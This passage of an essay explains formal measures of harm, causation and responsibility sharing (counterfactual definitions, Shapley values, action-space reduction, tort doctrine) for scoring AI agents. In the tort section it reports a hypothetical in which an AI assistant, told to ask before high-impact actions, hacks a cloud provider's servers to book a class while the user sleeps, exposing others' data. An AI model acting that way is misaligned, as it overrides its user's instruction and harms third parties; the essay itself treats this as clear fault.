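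Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment. Everyone who dies after Treatment 1 would also have died without it. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients. Half of those would have recovered on their own, so 10% of all patients die who would otherwise have lived.

Beckers and colleagues compare all the options at once. Four in five of the 20% who die after Treatment 1 would have survived with Treatment 2, which is 16% of all patients (0.2 × 0.8). Everyone killed by Treatment 2 counts as harmed, including those who would have died of the disease anyway, because the treatment preempted the disease as the cause of death.

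A score that counts only deaths gives the treatments the same value. Such a score depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as does a plain collision count. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, for any objective of this kind there is some change in the environment after which pursuing that objective leads to needless harm, even if the agent retrains in the changed environment. Harm is needless if another action would have been less harmful and at least as good for the person on average.

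The two groups have criticised each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' formula, an agent can never do harm by taking the default action. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison and need not be the recommended action. If the baseline is no treatment, the formula gives a harm greater than zero.

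In their own counterexample to the rival definition, a soldier is drowning in a river while an officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we assume the first sniper still doesn't fire when the officer attempts the rescue, the soldier survives. The officer's inaction therefore counts as causing the death and harming the soldier, although nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. H3 doesn't prevent this result, because the soldier would have died either way.

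Richens and colleagues avoid this result by holding things fixed only when there is a reason to. To deal with preemption, they let the user of the definition exclude particular causal routes, such as a theft's effect on what a second thief would have done. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply with two stories that have the same causal structure. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. Intuitively, the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. If those intuitions are right, no single formula based only on causal structure and utilities can fit both stories.

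In an expanded 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues still object to the but-for test, to comparing each treatment only with no treatment, and to using the untreated outcome as the default.

The default action has a practical advantage for evaluating AI agents because a tester can write down in advance what a competent clerk or driver would do, rerun the scenario with that behaviour, and compare the outcomes. The drawback is that preemption needs separate treatment. A default based on what a competent person would do is also already close to a standard of care.

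### When other agents respond

Holding other actors' behaviour fixed is harder to justify when those actors respond to the agent under test. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of a bodyguard who suspects that someone will poison a victim's dinner. The bodyguard can put an antidote in the water or the wine, and an assassin sees which drink has the antidote and poisons the other. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies.

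Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had stayed there. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) offers a possible repair. It argues that structural equations alone don't settle what caused what, and adds information about what is normal. In later versions of this idea, a counterfactual counts only if it is at least as normal as what happened. In this case, that condition rules out too many causes. An assassin who poisons the drink containing the antidote is behaving less normally than the real one, so the bodyguard's choice no longer counts as a cause. The poisoning is ruled out for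 the same reason, which leaves the death with no cause.

Triantafyllou and colleagues work with decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, in which several agents act step by step in a shared environment and each sees only part of it. Each agent has an information state, which contains everything it bases its next action on, and a policy that gives the probability of each action in that state. The researchers rewrite the process as a structural causal model in which all the randomness comes from outside variables. They can then change one action, keep the same random draws, and work out how the episode would have gone.

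They propose two properties that a definition of cause should have:

- Counterfactual eligibility: an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the counterfactual episode.
- Actual cause-witness minimality: the cause and the actions held fixed alongside it must together contain nothing superfluous.

The but-for test lacks the eligibility property. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second only if the water is still clean. The assassin poisons it at the first chance. Saving the victim would require changing that action and also blocking the second attempt. The but-for test therefore counts the assassin's inaction at the second chance as part of the cause of death, even though the assassin held back only because the water was already poisoned.

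The minimality property excludes the bodyguard's action from the cause. The explanation "the antidote was in the water while the poison was in the wine" includes the poisoning, and changing the poisoning alone would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's action is superfluous.

Their own definition starts with a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. Actions that the agents would have chosen with the same information in both episodes form the cause, and the others are background conditions. This clears the bodyguard, but the inaction of the officer on the river bank remains a cause, because saving the soldier takes both a rescue attempt and a first sniper who holds fire.

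The researchers also found a loophole in the degree of responsibility, which can give a more determined killer a lower score. An assassin who would have poisoned the water only once has a degree of 1, while one who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, because saving the victim takes two changes. The researchers' version ignores an agent's own background actions when counting changes, so both assassins get a degree of 1.

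To see how much the choice of definition matters, the researchers used a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each of four players holds cards numbered from 1 to N. In each round, every player bids one card for a prize card, and the team with the higher total wins the prize card's value in points. For each N from 4 to 8, they analysed 50 games that the team under study had failed to win and looked for the actions that caused the failure.

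With N = 6, the team takes 12 actions per game. In at least half of the games, the causes identified by the Halpern-Pearl definition included two or more actions that the eligibility property rules out, and those identified by the but-for test included three or more. The Halpern-Pearl definition also typically produced at least 13 causes per game, four or more of which violated minimality.

In the most affected games, correcting these violations changed the two players' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50% to 112%, depending on how the researchers calculated responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's measure was the most sensitive to eligibility violations, but correcting minimality violations changed its result in only 1 of the 250 games. The experiment shows that two reasonable definitions can give very different results for the same game, but not that the researchers' definition is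 the right one, since they wrote the properties themselves.

### What the verdicts depend on

All these definitions identify causes relative to a model, so the result depends on the choices of whoever builds it. If the model of Suzy and Billy leaves out whose rock hit the bottle, the two throws look alike, and under the 2015 definition neither is a cause by itself. Halpern often recommends adding variables in such cases, but knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one. Beckers and colleagues regard the freedom to choose a default as a feature because it makes disagreements explicit. That is a good argument in court, where both sides can argue for their model, but a weaker one for a benchmark, where one party usually chooses the model. The benchmark's designers should at least fix the variables, options and defaults before they see any results.

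Even a correct list of variables may not be enough to determine whether an agent's action caused a harm. Suppose a simulated customer cancels an order half the time, whether the agent is polite or curt. In one model, the agent's manner makes no difference. In another, half of the customers cancel only when the agent is curt, and the other half only when it is polite. Both models predict the same records. But if a customer cancels after a curt reply, politeness would have saved the order in the second model and not in the first. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and resolve it by assuming a particular family of models. A simulator that reuses its random draws also resolves it by assumption, and replaying language-model agents is even harder.

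Computation is another limit. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single act is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large model. With 20 other yes-or-no variables, a tester could choose among about a million sets of variables to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm to be small enough for this not to matter. Richens and colleagues disagree because even their own simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes. The researchers in the Goofspiel experiment used exhaustive search and limited each cause and its background conditions to four actions in total.

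A cause need not be a fault, as the case of Hughes showed, and this is the most important limit for scoring. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore separates causal involvement, responsibility and blame, drawing on psychological theories in which an excuse can reduce blame while responsibility remains. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the alternatives open to the agent out of their definitions, though both seem necessary for moral judgments.

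### Scoring the two cases

In the invoice case, the agent under test is an actual cause of the loss with a degree of responsibility of 1. If the default is that the company keeps its money, the agent strictly harmed the company by 10,000 euros. The default-action formula gives the same amount if the default is to check the number, but zero if the default is to pay without checking. A company where nobody checks could therefore clear the agent by treating the company's usual practice as the default.

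The scripted approver also has a degree of 1, as long as the model includes refusal as an option. A tester who thinks a script has no options can model the approver with only one possible action. The approval is then no longer a cause, because AC2 requires an alternative action, but the verdict on the agent under test stays the same.

If a competent approver catches the error, there is no loss and AC1 fails, so the agent under test has caused no harm. Its degree of blame for skipping the check is still above zero, because that depends on what the agent believed beforehand, not on the outcome. With the figures used earlier, multiplying a degree of blame of 0.002 by a loss of 10,000 euros gives a charge of 20 euros. The charge rises to 200 euros if the agent should have known that the approver approves everything. Either charge applies whether or not the money is lost, whereas a count of losses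 includes only the cases where it is.

If the driver in the braking case takes two seconds to react, the hard braking and the slow reaction are both but-for causes, each with a degree of 1, so the definitions don't distinguish the car that braked for a plastic bag from the driver who wasn't looking.

Whether the test car's braking caused the collision with the replayed car depends on the alternative action it is compared with. Braking caused the collision if the alternative is holding speed, but not if it is a gentler stop at 3.9 m/s², because the replayed car would still have hit the test car, though at a closing speed of about 12.5 m/s instead of 15 m/s. If the gentler stop is the default action, the harm is only the extra damage from the faster impact.

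Now suppose the object is a child and the default action is to brake hard. The test car braked hard, so the default-action formula gives zero harm. Under conditions H1 to H3, however, the test car strictly harmed anyone hurt in the vehicle behind, since they would have been fine if the test car had kept going and hit the child.

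## Dividing responsibility among several agents

In the invoice case, all three actors have a degree of responsibility of 1. This is a problem only if the actors must split a fixed total of responsibility, as they would split compensation. Scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, but a tester may still want shares, for example to find out how much of a team's losses came from one agent.

The usual way to calculate shares is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a rule for dividing what a group earns together. Each party's share is the amount by which the total rises when that party joins the group, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could join one at a time.

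To apply the rule to a loss, let v(S) be the amount that the actors in set S could have saved by acting correctly while everyone else did what they actually did. With n actors, actor i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set.

Any one of the three actors in the invoice case could have prevented the whole 10,000 euro loss. Whoever joins first therefore accounts for all 10,000 euros, and the other two add nothing. The three can join in six orders, and each comes first in two, so each is assigned 2/6 of the loss, or about 3,333 euros.

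If the tester treats the scripted approver as part of the environment, only two players and two orders remain, and each player is charged 5,000 euros. This raises the charge to the agent under test by half, although its behavior has not changed. If the tester instead adds a fourth player, such as a bank that could have compared the account number with the supplier's name, the agent's charge falls to 2,500 euros.

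The score therefore depends on whom the tester counts as a player. The developer of the tested agent benefits from a long list of players, so the tester should fix the list in advance and use the same one for every agent. Even a share of one half may be too small to make an agent careful, as it was in the economic model of accidents.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) raises another objection, that the Shapley value may assign more blame to agents that contribute more to the task. An agent that does most of the work also has most of the opportunities to change the result.

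### Partners with different abilities

A tester can include every actor in the calculation, instead of deciding who is a player, and account for what each could have done. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* does this for two vehicles approaching a junction in snow. They crash unless at least one stops. Vehicle 1 has a 20% chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and vehicle 2 has a 60% chance. Neither brakes, so they crash.

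For each set of vehicles, the method keeps the actual behaviour of the vehicles in the set and has the others do whatever makes a crash least likely. The chance of a crash is then:

- 1 if both vehicles keep their actual behaviour
- 0.6 if only vehicle 1 does, because vehicle 2 brakes
- 0.2 if only vehicle 2 does, because vehicle 1 brakes
- 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if neither does.

The Shapley value gives vehicle 1 a responsibility of ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and vehicle 2 ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. Vehicle 1 gets more because its brakes were more likely to work. The two figures add to 0.88, and nobody is responsible for the remaining 0.12, the risk that the snow would have caused a crash even if both had braked.

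The same method shows how vehicle 1's figure changes with its partner. Vehicle 1 fails to brake in every row of this table.

| Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 1's responsibility | Vehicle 2's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes, with a 60% chance of failing to stop | 0.48 | 0 |
| Doesn't brake, and would have had a 60% chance of failing | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Doesn't brake, but would certainly have stopped | 0.40 | 0.60 |
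| Cannot brake at all, like a replayed car | 0.80 | 0 |

A careless partner raises vehicle 1's figure from 0.48 to 0.64, because the partner's carelessness makes a crash more likely and the Shapley value splits the increase between the two vehicles. A replayed partner raises it to 0.80. Vehicle 1's figure therefore depends on its partner as well as its own driving, so the figures for two test cars are comparable only if both cars face the same partner.

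In the invoice case, the scripted approver has only one possible action, so this method gives it a share of zero and the other two actors half each. The shares would be the same if the approver were left off the list.

In the braking case, the driver who takes two seconds to react and the test car that brakes hard for a plastic bag each get half the responsibility, since either could have prevented the collision. If the car behind is replayed, the result depends on the test car's options. If the test car could have held its speed, it gets all the responsibility and the replayed car gets none, even if the test car rightly stopped for a child. If the test car's only options are different ways of stopping, no one is responsible, because every stop ends in a collision.

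### Blame for groups that could have coordinated

Calculating the Shapley value requires a figure for what each group could have done, and that figure may depend on how hard it is for the members to work together. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of 100 fishermen on a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish die. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each overfishes too. Since no fisherman could have made much difference alone, a measure based on what each could have changed assigns each almost no blame, although the group is clearly to blame.

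Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group. They compare what happened with what the group could have brought about by coordinating, for instance by agreeing to fine anyone who overfishes. The group's blameworthiness is

δ × (N − c) / N

where δ is how much less likely coordination would have made the bad outcome, c is the extra cost of coordinating, and N sets how far cost counts as an excuse. A larger N makes the excuse weaker. If several plans were possible, the one that gives the highest blameworthiness counts. Suppose a system of fines would have cut the chance of losing the fish from 1 to 0.1, at a cost of 20, and N is 100. The group's blameworthiness is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the fishermen had no common language, c would be much higher and the blameworthiness close to zero.

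One way to divide a group's blameworthiness among its members is to impose three conditions. The members' individual figures must add up to the group's. An agent's figure must not depend on its name. And if an agent adds at least as much to every group's blameworthiness in one situation as in another, its figure must be at least as high in the first situation. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions.

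If the 100 fishermen are alike, each gets 0.0072. The total is now sensible, but each fisherman's figure is still almost zero, which was the original complaint.

In a second example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, and five members vote no. One of the five believed that the others were each 60% likely to vote yes, that members could raise these chances by pressuring each other, and that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000 units. Her blameworthiness is 0.073, and the group's is 0.390. If changing her vote had cost only 500 units, hers would have been 0.120. If she had thought pressure less effective, the group's blameworthiness would have fallen to 0.317, but hers would have risen slightly, to 0.079, because her own vote would have mattered more. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still has a blameworthiness of 0.022, because she too could have pressured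 the others.

AI agents that exchange messages can often coordinate with little effort. On this definition, the agent under test in the invoice case may be to blame both for skipping its own check and for not asking the copying agent to confirm the account number. A careless partner that would respond to a reminder adds to what the group could have done, but a scripted approver does not, because no message can change its behaviour.

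### Five methods compared

Friedenberg and Halpern limit each agent to one action. In their 2021 comparison of blame methods, Triantafyllou and colleagues consider agents that act over many steps towards a shared reward. The amount to divide is the shortfall, meaning the difference between the best expected reward the team could have achieved and the one its actual behaviour gives. They compare five methods:

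- Marginal contribution charges each agent what it could have gained for the team by improving alone.
- The Shapley value averages each agent's contribution over all orders of joining.
- The Banzhaf index uses the same contributions but gives every set of other agents equal weight.
- Max-efficient rationality charges as much as possible in total without charging any group more than its members could have gained together.
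- Average participation, the researchers' own method, takes what each set of agents could have gained, divides it equally among the members who can make a difference, and averages the results over all sets.

The table shows which of four desirable properties each method has. The last column gives each method's result for the invoice case, with the approver counted as a player who could have refused.

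| Method | Never charges more than the shortfall | Always charges the whole shortfall | Treats equal agents equally | Never charges an agent more for improving | Charge per actor, invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | No | No | Yes | Yes | 10,000 |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3,333 |
| Banzhaf index | No | No | Yes | No | 2,500 |
| Max-efficient rationality | Yes | No | No | No | Any split of 10,000 |
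| Average participation | Yes | In a weaker form | Yes | In a weaker form | 3,333 |

All five methods assign no responsibility to an agent that could not have made a difference in any group. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can have both this property and all of the last three properties in the table.

Their proof uses two agents who each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0, 2 if one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2, and 0.9 for any other pair. Suppose both choose 0. The shortfall is 2, and either agent could have removed it by choosing 2, so each gets a charge of 1. If agent 1 switches to 1, the team earns 0.9 whatever agent 2 chooses, and the shortfall drops to 1.1. Agent 1 now bears the whole shortfall, so its charge rises from 1 to 1.1 even though it improved the result.

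The same problem appeared in a simulation in which two agents steer one figure across a grid. One agent chooses the moves, and the other can override them for a penalty. The second agent serves the team best when it has an accurate model of the first, so it should receive the least blame then. It did under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

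Marginal contribution did badly in a second simulation, where several of four agents might have to change their behaviour together. It attributed more than the whole shortfall to the agents when one could fix the problem alone, and none of it when at least two had to change. The Shapley value attributed exactly the shortfall every time.

These calculations assume that the tester knows how each agent behaves in every situation. When the researchers had only estimates and put them straight into the Shapley formula, it typically assigned an agent too much blame. A cautious version, which assigns each agent the least blame consistent with the evidence, never assigned too much. But it left more of the shortfall unassigned and took about 92 seconds to run in the four-agent simulation instead of 2.

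Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no single method is best, because the desirable properties conflict. The purpose of the score can help a tester choose. The Shapley value suits compensation, because its shares add up to the loss. Marginal contribution suits training, at least where one agent can make a difference alone, because an agent never gets more blame for improving.

None of the five methods accounts for fault. The researchers describe a crash between two drivers, both driving below the speed limit. One ignores a stop sign but, by assumption, could have done nothing to avoid the crash. The other would probably have avoided it by speeding. A method based only on outcomes assigns more blame to the second driver, who obeyed the law. An agent with a careless partner may therefore have to break a rule to avoid being blamed.

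### Responsibility without a fixed total

Some philosophers deny that a group's responsibility always divides into shares. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who in 1968 compared such responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the way the ingredients combine. No ingredient accounts for a particular fraction of the flavour.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) works in the opposite direction from the Shapley value, which divides a group total among individuals. It gives each decision a number between 0 and 1, based on how far the decision raised the probability of a bad outcome, and combines these numbers into a figure for the group. The individual numbers don't have to add up to a fixed total. The conditions that set a minimum for an agent's contribution are incompatible with those that set a maximum, so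 the paper offers two measures, one for each set of conditions.

They also leave out the probabilities of other agents' actions, partly because these would allow excuses they don't want to accept. In one of their examples, two parts of a computer system can each run a costly test for a fault, and the second doesn't know whether the first has done so. If neither runs it, the likelihood that the other would have run it excuses neither. Similarly, an agent that skips the check on an invoice could not excuse itself by saying that the approver catches nine errors out of ten. Under Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, by contrast, that expectation cuts the agent's blame by 90%.

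Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, separate three kinds of causal responsibility for the result of a joint plan:

- Active: given what the agent did, nobody else could have prevented the outcome, but the agent could have.
- Passive: the agent could have prevented the outcome if everyone else had acted as they did.
- Contributive: the agent belongs to a group whose actions led to the outcome, and the group could not have produced it without the agent.

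In the invoice case, the agent under test has passive and contributive responsibility. It does not have active responsibility, because the copying agent could have entered the right number. If the tester plants the wrong number and also scripts the approver, the agent under test is the only actor that could have prevented the loss, so it also has active responsibility. The Shapley value then also assigns it the full 10,000 euros.

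Mu and Oren measure an agent's responsibility by looking at the possible histories in which the outcome does or doesn't occur, either counting them or adding up their probabilities. The two methods can give very different results. In their test, two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each does so 75% of the time. In a single round, mutual cooperation is one of four possible histories, or 25% by count, but its probability is 56%. A third measure, based on entropy, uses the rate at which the number of histories grows with their length. It can distinguish long tasks of different difficulty even when the probability of success approaches zero in all of them.

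### Measuring influence without an accident

All the methods so far start from a bad outcome or the probability of one. In traffic, a tester can also measure how far one actor limits what another can safely do, even if nothing goes wrong. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, define the influence of actor i on actor j as

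(Vⱼ expected − Vⱼ actual) / Vⱼ expected

where Vⱼ is the size of the set of moves that j could make without a collision. "Actual" refers to what i really did, and "expected" to what i would normally do in that situation. The researchers limit the result to between −1 and 1, and add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

An earlier version of the measure counted moves on a grid. If a cyclist would have had ten safe moves and a car's swerve leaves six, the car's influence is (10 − 6) / 10 = 0.4. The 2025 version allows any acceleration in any direction up to a maximum. It divides this range into small patches and adds up those that contain no collision. In one example, a robot makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path. The pedestrian's safe range is 30% smaller than if the robot had kept its speed and direction, so the robot's influence is 0.3. The pedestrian slows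 down, which makes the robot's safe range 10% larger, so the pedestrian's influence is −0.1.

The result does not depend on what the affected actor chooses to do. In another example, one actor approaches a second from behind while a third cuts across in front. The rear actor's influence on the middle one is 0.2 and the front actor's is 0.1, whether the middle actor brakes and gets hit, speeds up and hits the one in front, or escapes.

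That property is useful when the other car is replayed. In a simplified braking case, suppose the following car can brake at any rate from 0 to 8 m/s², starting at the same moment as the test car. If the test car holds its speed, every rate is safe. If it stops at 6 m/s², the follower has 38.75 m in which to stop and must brake at 15² / (2 × 38.75) = 2.9 m/s² or more. The test car's braking has therefore removed 2.9 / 8, or 36%, of the follower's options. A gentler stop at 3.9 m/s² removes 29%. These figures are the same for an attentive driver, a careless one and a replayed car, so the tester can score the braking without counting a collision that the replay made unavoidable.

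The measure is less helpful for judging the car behind. If its expected move is to hold its speed, a replayed car or an inattentive driver that does so and runs into the test car has an influence of zero. The expected move depends only on the situation at the start of the period under study, so to make braking the expected move, the tester would need to start a new period after the test car had slowed. The choice of expected move matters just as much for the test car. If the expected response to a child in the road is to brake hard, doing so has an influence of zero.

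George and colleagues' method ignores which way actors are facing, so it suits pedestrians better than cars, and its calculation is too slow for real-time use. It also fails when two actors block the same moves. If two people rush at someone standing between them, the method assigns each an influence of zero, because removing either would leave the other in the way.

George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) fix this in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* by replacing the behaviour of a whole group at once. In their main example, a robot crosses the paths of seven pedestrians on a grid. The robot and one of the pedestrians both block the same two moves of another pedestrian, but the researchers see this effect only when they consider the pair together. The robot limits three of the pedestrians when measured individually and all seven when measured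 in groups.

The researchers then rank the actors that limit each person's options. The top tier contains actors that do so alone, or in a group where no member has any effect alone. Lower tiers contain those whose effect appears only after the researchers also replace the behaviour of the actors above them. In the robot example, this ranking was close to one based on the Shapley value, with a rank correlation of at least 0.93 for every affected actor. The Shapley value requires a calculation for every possible group, which means 128 groups for seven other actors and about a million for twenty. The ranking can skip some of these groups, but it doesn't give each actor a share of responsibility. The researchers suggest using the Shapley value afterwards if someone has to divide a penalty.

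## How tort law finds and divides fault

The methods for dividing responsibility among several agents can assign blame to a driver for keeping to the speed limit, because they are based only on what each actor could have changed. Tort law, the branch of civil law under which people pay for harm they wrongfully cause, starts with what each person ought to have done. Judges have also had two centuries of practice with accidents in which several people were careless at once.

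### The steps of a negligence claim

Most accident claims are for negligence. A claimant has to prove harm and four other things: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm is of a kind that falls within the scope of liability. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* is the standard summary of the US rules. It has no legal force of its own, but judges often follow it. One volume covers physical and emotional harm, and another covers apportionment, the division of liability among several people.

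A hypothetical case in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) shows how the steps apply to an AI agent. The discussion paper, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports the views of more than 20 members of the country's legal community. In the case, Alice uses a general-purpose AI assistant from Company Y and has told it to ask her before taking any high-impact action. She asks it to book a popular class when registration opens at midnight. Her details are in a document hosted by a cloud company, Z, whose service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers. The intrusion prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft.

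Courts first ask whether the defendant had a duty to take care towards the claimant. Under the Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty. Courts recognise a duty less readily for purely financial loss, and Singapore's courts also require a close enough relationship between the parties. The working group agreed that harm to Z was foreseeable but doubted that Y's relationship with Z was close enough, because if it were, Y might owe a duty to the whole world.

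A defendant breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care. The Restatement's main factors for deciding this are the likelihood of harm, its possible severity, and the burden of preventing it. The economic model of care uses the same three quantities. The working group started from what each party controlled. Company Y, for example, could have tested whether the agent followed instructions and given users a way to approve its actions. The group proposed judging Alice against the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and questioned whether such a user should have to watch the agent constantly.

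The third step is factual cause. The but-for test does not specify what should replace the act, so judges replace the careless conduct with reasonable conduct and ask whether the harm would still have happened. Suppose Alice's instructions were not careful enough. According to its reasoning log, the agent judged the hack to be a high-impact action that required her permission, but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up. Better instructions would probably not have prevented the hack, so any carelessness on her part was not a cause. The working group warned, however, that these logs do not always reflect how a model reached its decision.

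The last step limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In a standard example, a man hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, so he is not liable for the broken toe. Courts in Singapore similarly ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, though usually not exactly how it would happen. A company that lets an agent trade on its behalf may not foresee that the agent will steal from other people's accounts, but it can foresee financial loss.

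Some members of the group argued that everyone now knows AI agents behave unexpectedly, so unexpected behaviour is foreseeable. But that argument would make developers liable for almost anything unless the type of harm is defined.

The group accepted that the hack could have happened even if everyone in Alice's case had taken reasonable care. In that case, Z would get no compensation under negligence law. A tester has an easier task because they can score the agent's own conduct against the standard of care. A human assistant who broke into a company's servers to book a class would clearly be at fault, whatever precautions the employer had taken.

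### When someone else was careless too

For much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, claimants in Britain and the United States who had been careless themselves usually recovered nothing. The rule, called contributory negligence, goes back to *Butterfield v Forrester* (1809), in which a man riding too fast hit a pole that the defendant had left across part of the road. He lost his claim because he could have avoided the pole with ordinary care.

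Courts soon softened the rule. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), the defendant's wagon ran over a donkey that the claimant had left on a road with its front feet tied together. The claimant won because the wagon's driver could still have avoided the animal. This doctrine later became known as last clear chance. Under it, the person with the final opportunity to prevent the harm bears the whole loss.

Most places have replaced the old rule, which barred claimants from any compensation if they were partly at fault, with comparative fault, which reduces their compensation by their percentage of the fault. Britain made this change by statute in 1945, while Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, DC still keep versions of the old bar. Some US states use "pure" comparative fault, which applies the reduction however large the claimant's share is. Others refuse any payment once that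 share passes a threshold, usually 50%.

Suppose the collision in the braking case does 10,000 euros of damage to the test car, and its owner sues the driver behind. The table shows what the owner recovers if the test car was 20% or 60% at fault.

| Rule | Test car 20% at fault | Test car 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence as a full bar | 0 | 0 |
| Full bar, but the driver behind had the last clear chance | 10,000 | 10,000 |
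| Pure comparative fault | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Comparative fault with a 50% threshold | 8,000 | 0 |

A benchmark that labels each collision "at fault" or "not at fault" resembles the last row, because a small change in judgment near the threshold reverses the result.

Under comparative fault, both parties remain responsible. A defendant may instead argue that someone else's later act broke the connection between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. Lawyers call any later act that contributes to the harm an intervening cause. If it relieves the earlier wrongdoer of all liability, they also call it a superseding cause.

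Section 34 of the Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm replaces this distinction with the ordinary test for scope of liability. A careless defendant's liability extends only to harm that results from one of the risks that made the conduct careless, and someone else's independent act does not in itself end that liability. In the invoice case, failing to check an account number is careless because the money may go to the wrong account. That risk covers both a copying mistake and a fraudster's forged invoice.

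Under Section 19, which concerns the earlier question of breach, conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct. For example, it can be negligent to lend a car to a drunk friend. An agent whose job is to check payments therefore isn't excused for missing a mistake just because someone else made it.

Under both sections, reasonable care depends on how likely the misconduct is and how burdensome it would be to guard against, so an actor isn't responsible for all the misconduct it could have prevented.

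### How courts set the percentages

Section 8 of the Restatement's apportionment volume gives two factors for setting each person's percentage of responsibility. One is the nature of the person's risky conduct, including any awareness of the risk, indifference to it or intention to cause harm. The other is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm.

English courts look at blameworthiness and "causal potency" when dividing fault. Causal potency is awkward to apply when both parties' acts were but-for causes, since neither act could have produced the harm alone. It often increases a driver's share of fault in collisions with pedestrians, because a car can do far more damage than a person on foot.

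Several Canadian provinces divide liability by degree of fault alone. In *Alberta Wheat Pool v Northwest Pile Driving* (2000), British Columbia's Court of Appeal described degree of fault as how far each party's conduct departed from the standard of reasonable care. This approach is easier to adapt to a test, because a tester can measure some departures directly, such as metres of following distance or seconds spent looking away. But there is no natural way to compare ten metres of missing distance with one second of inattention.

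The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Jackson v Murray* (2015) shows how much judgment is involved in dividing fault. A 13-year-old girl got off a school minibus on a country road in Scotland and stepped out from behind it into the path of a car doing about 50 mph. The driver had seen the minibus but had not slowed down in case a child crossed. He would have avoided her if he had been driving at a reasonable speed and keeping a proper lookout, and the accident would also not have happened if she had waited for him to pass.

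The trial judge held the girl 90% responsible. The first appeal court reduced her share to 70%, and the Supreme Court reduced it to 50%, by three votes to two. For every £100,000 of loss, she would have received £10,000, £30,000 and £50,000 under the three rulings. The judges agreed on how the accident happened but gave different weight to a child's misjudgment and an adult's decision not to slow down.

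Lord Reed, writing for the majority, thought no court could show that its division was correct. The driver had breached a duty to someone else, whereas the girl had failed to look after herself, so the two kinds of fault are not directly comparable. Appeal courts therefore change a division only when it falls outside the range of reasonable disagreement.

If a benchmark uses percentages of fault, several people should grade each case independently, and the published results should include how far the graders differ. A five-point gap between two agents means little if graders can differ by forty points on the same collision.

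### Who pays when several people are liable

After dividing the fault, a court has to decide whom the victim can collect from. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can then seek contributions from the rest.

Suppose the company in the invoice case has a claim against two suppliers, one 60% at fault and the other 40%, and the first is bankrupt. With several liability, the company recovers 4,000 euros of its 10,000-euro loss. With joint and several liability, it recovers all 10,000 from the second supplier, which then has a worthless claim against the first. Because the states differ so much, the American Law Institute sets out five alternative "tracks". These include the two rules above, reallocating an uncollectable share, and making the rule depend on a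 defendant's percentage of fault or on the type of damages.

Joint and several liability mainly determines who bears the risk that a wrongdoer cannot pay. An evaluation score does not compensate anyone, so a tester has no uncollectable share to reassign. Giving each agent only its own share, as several liability does, is enough to describe its fault.

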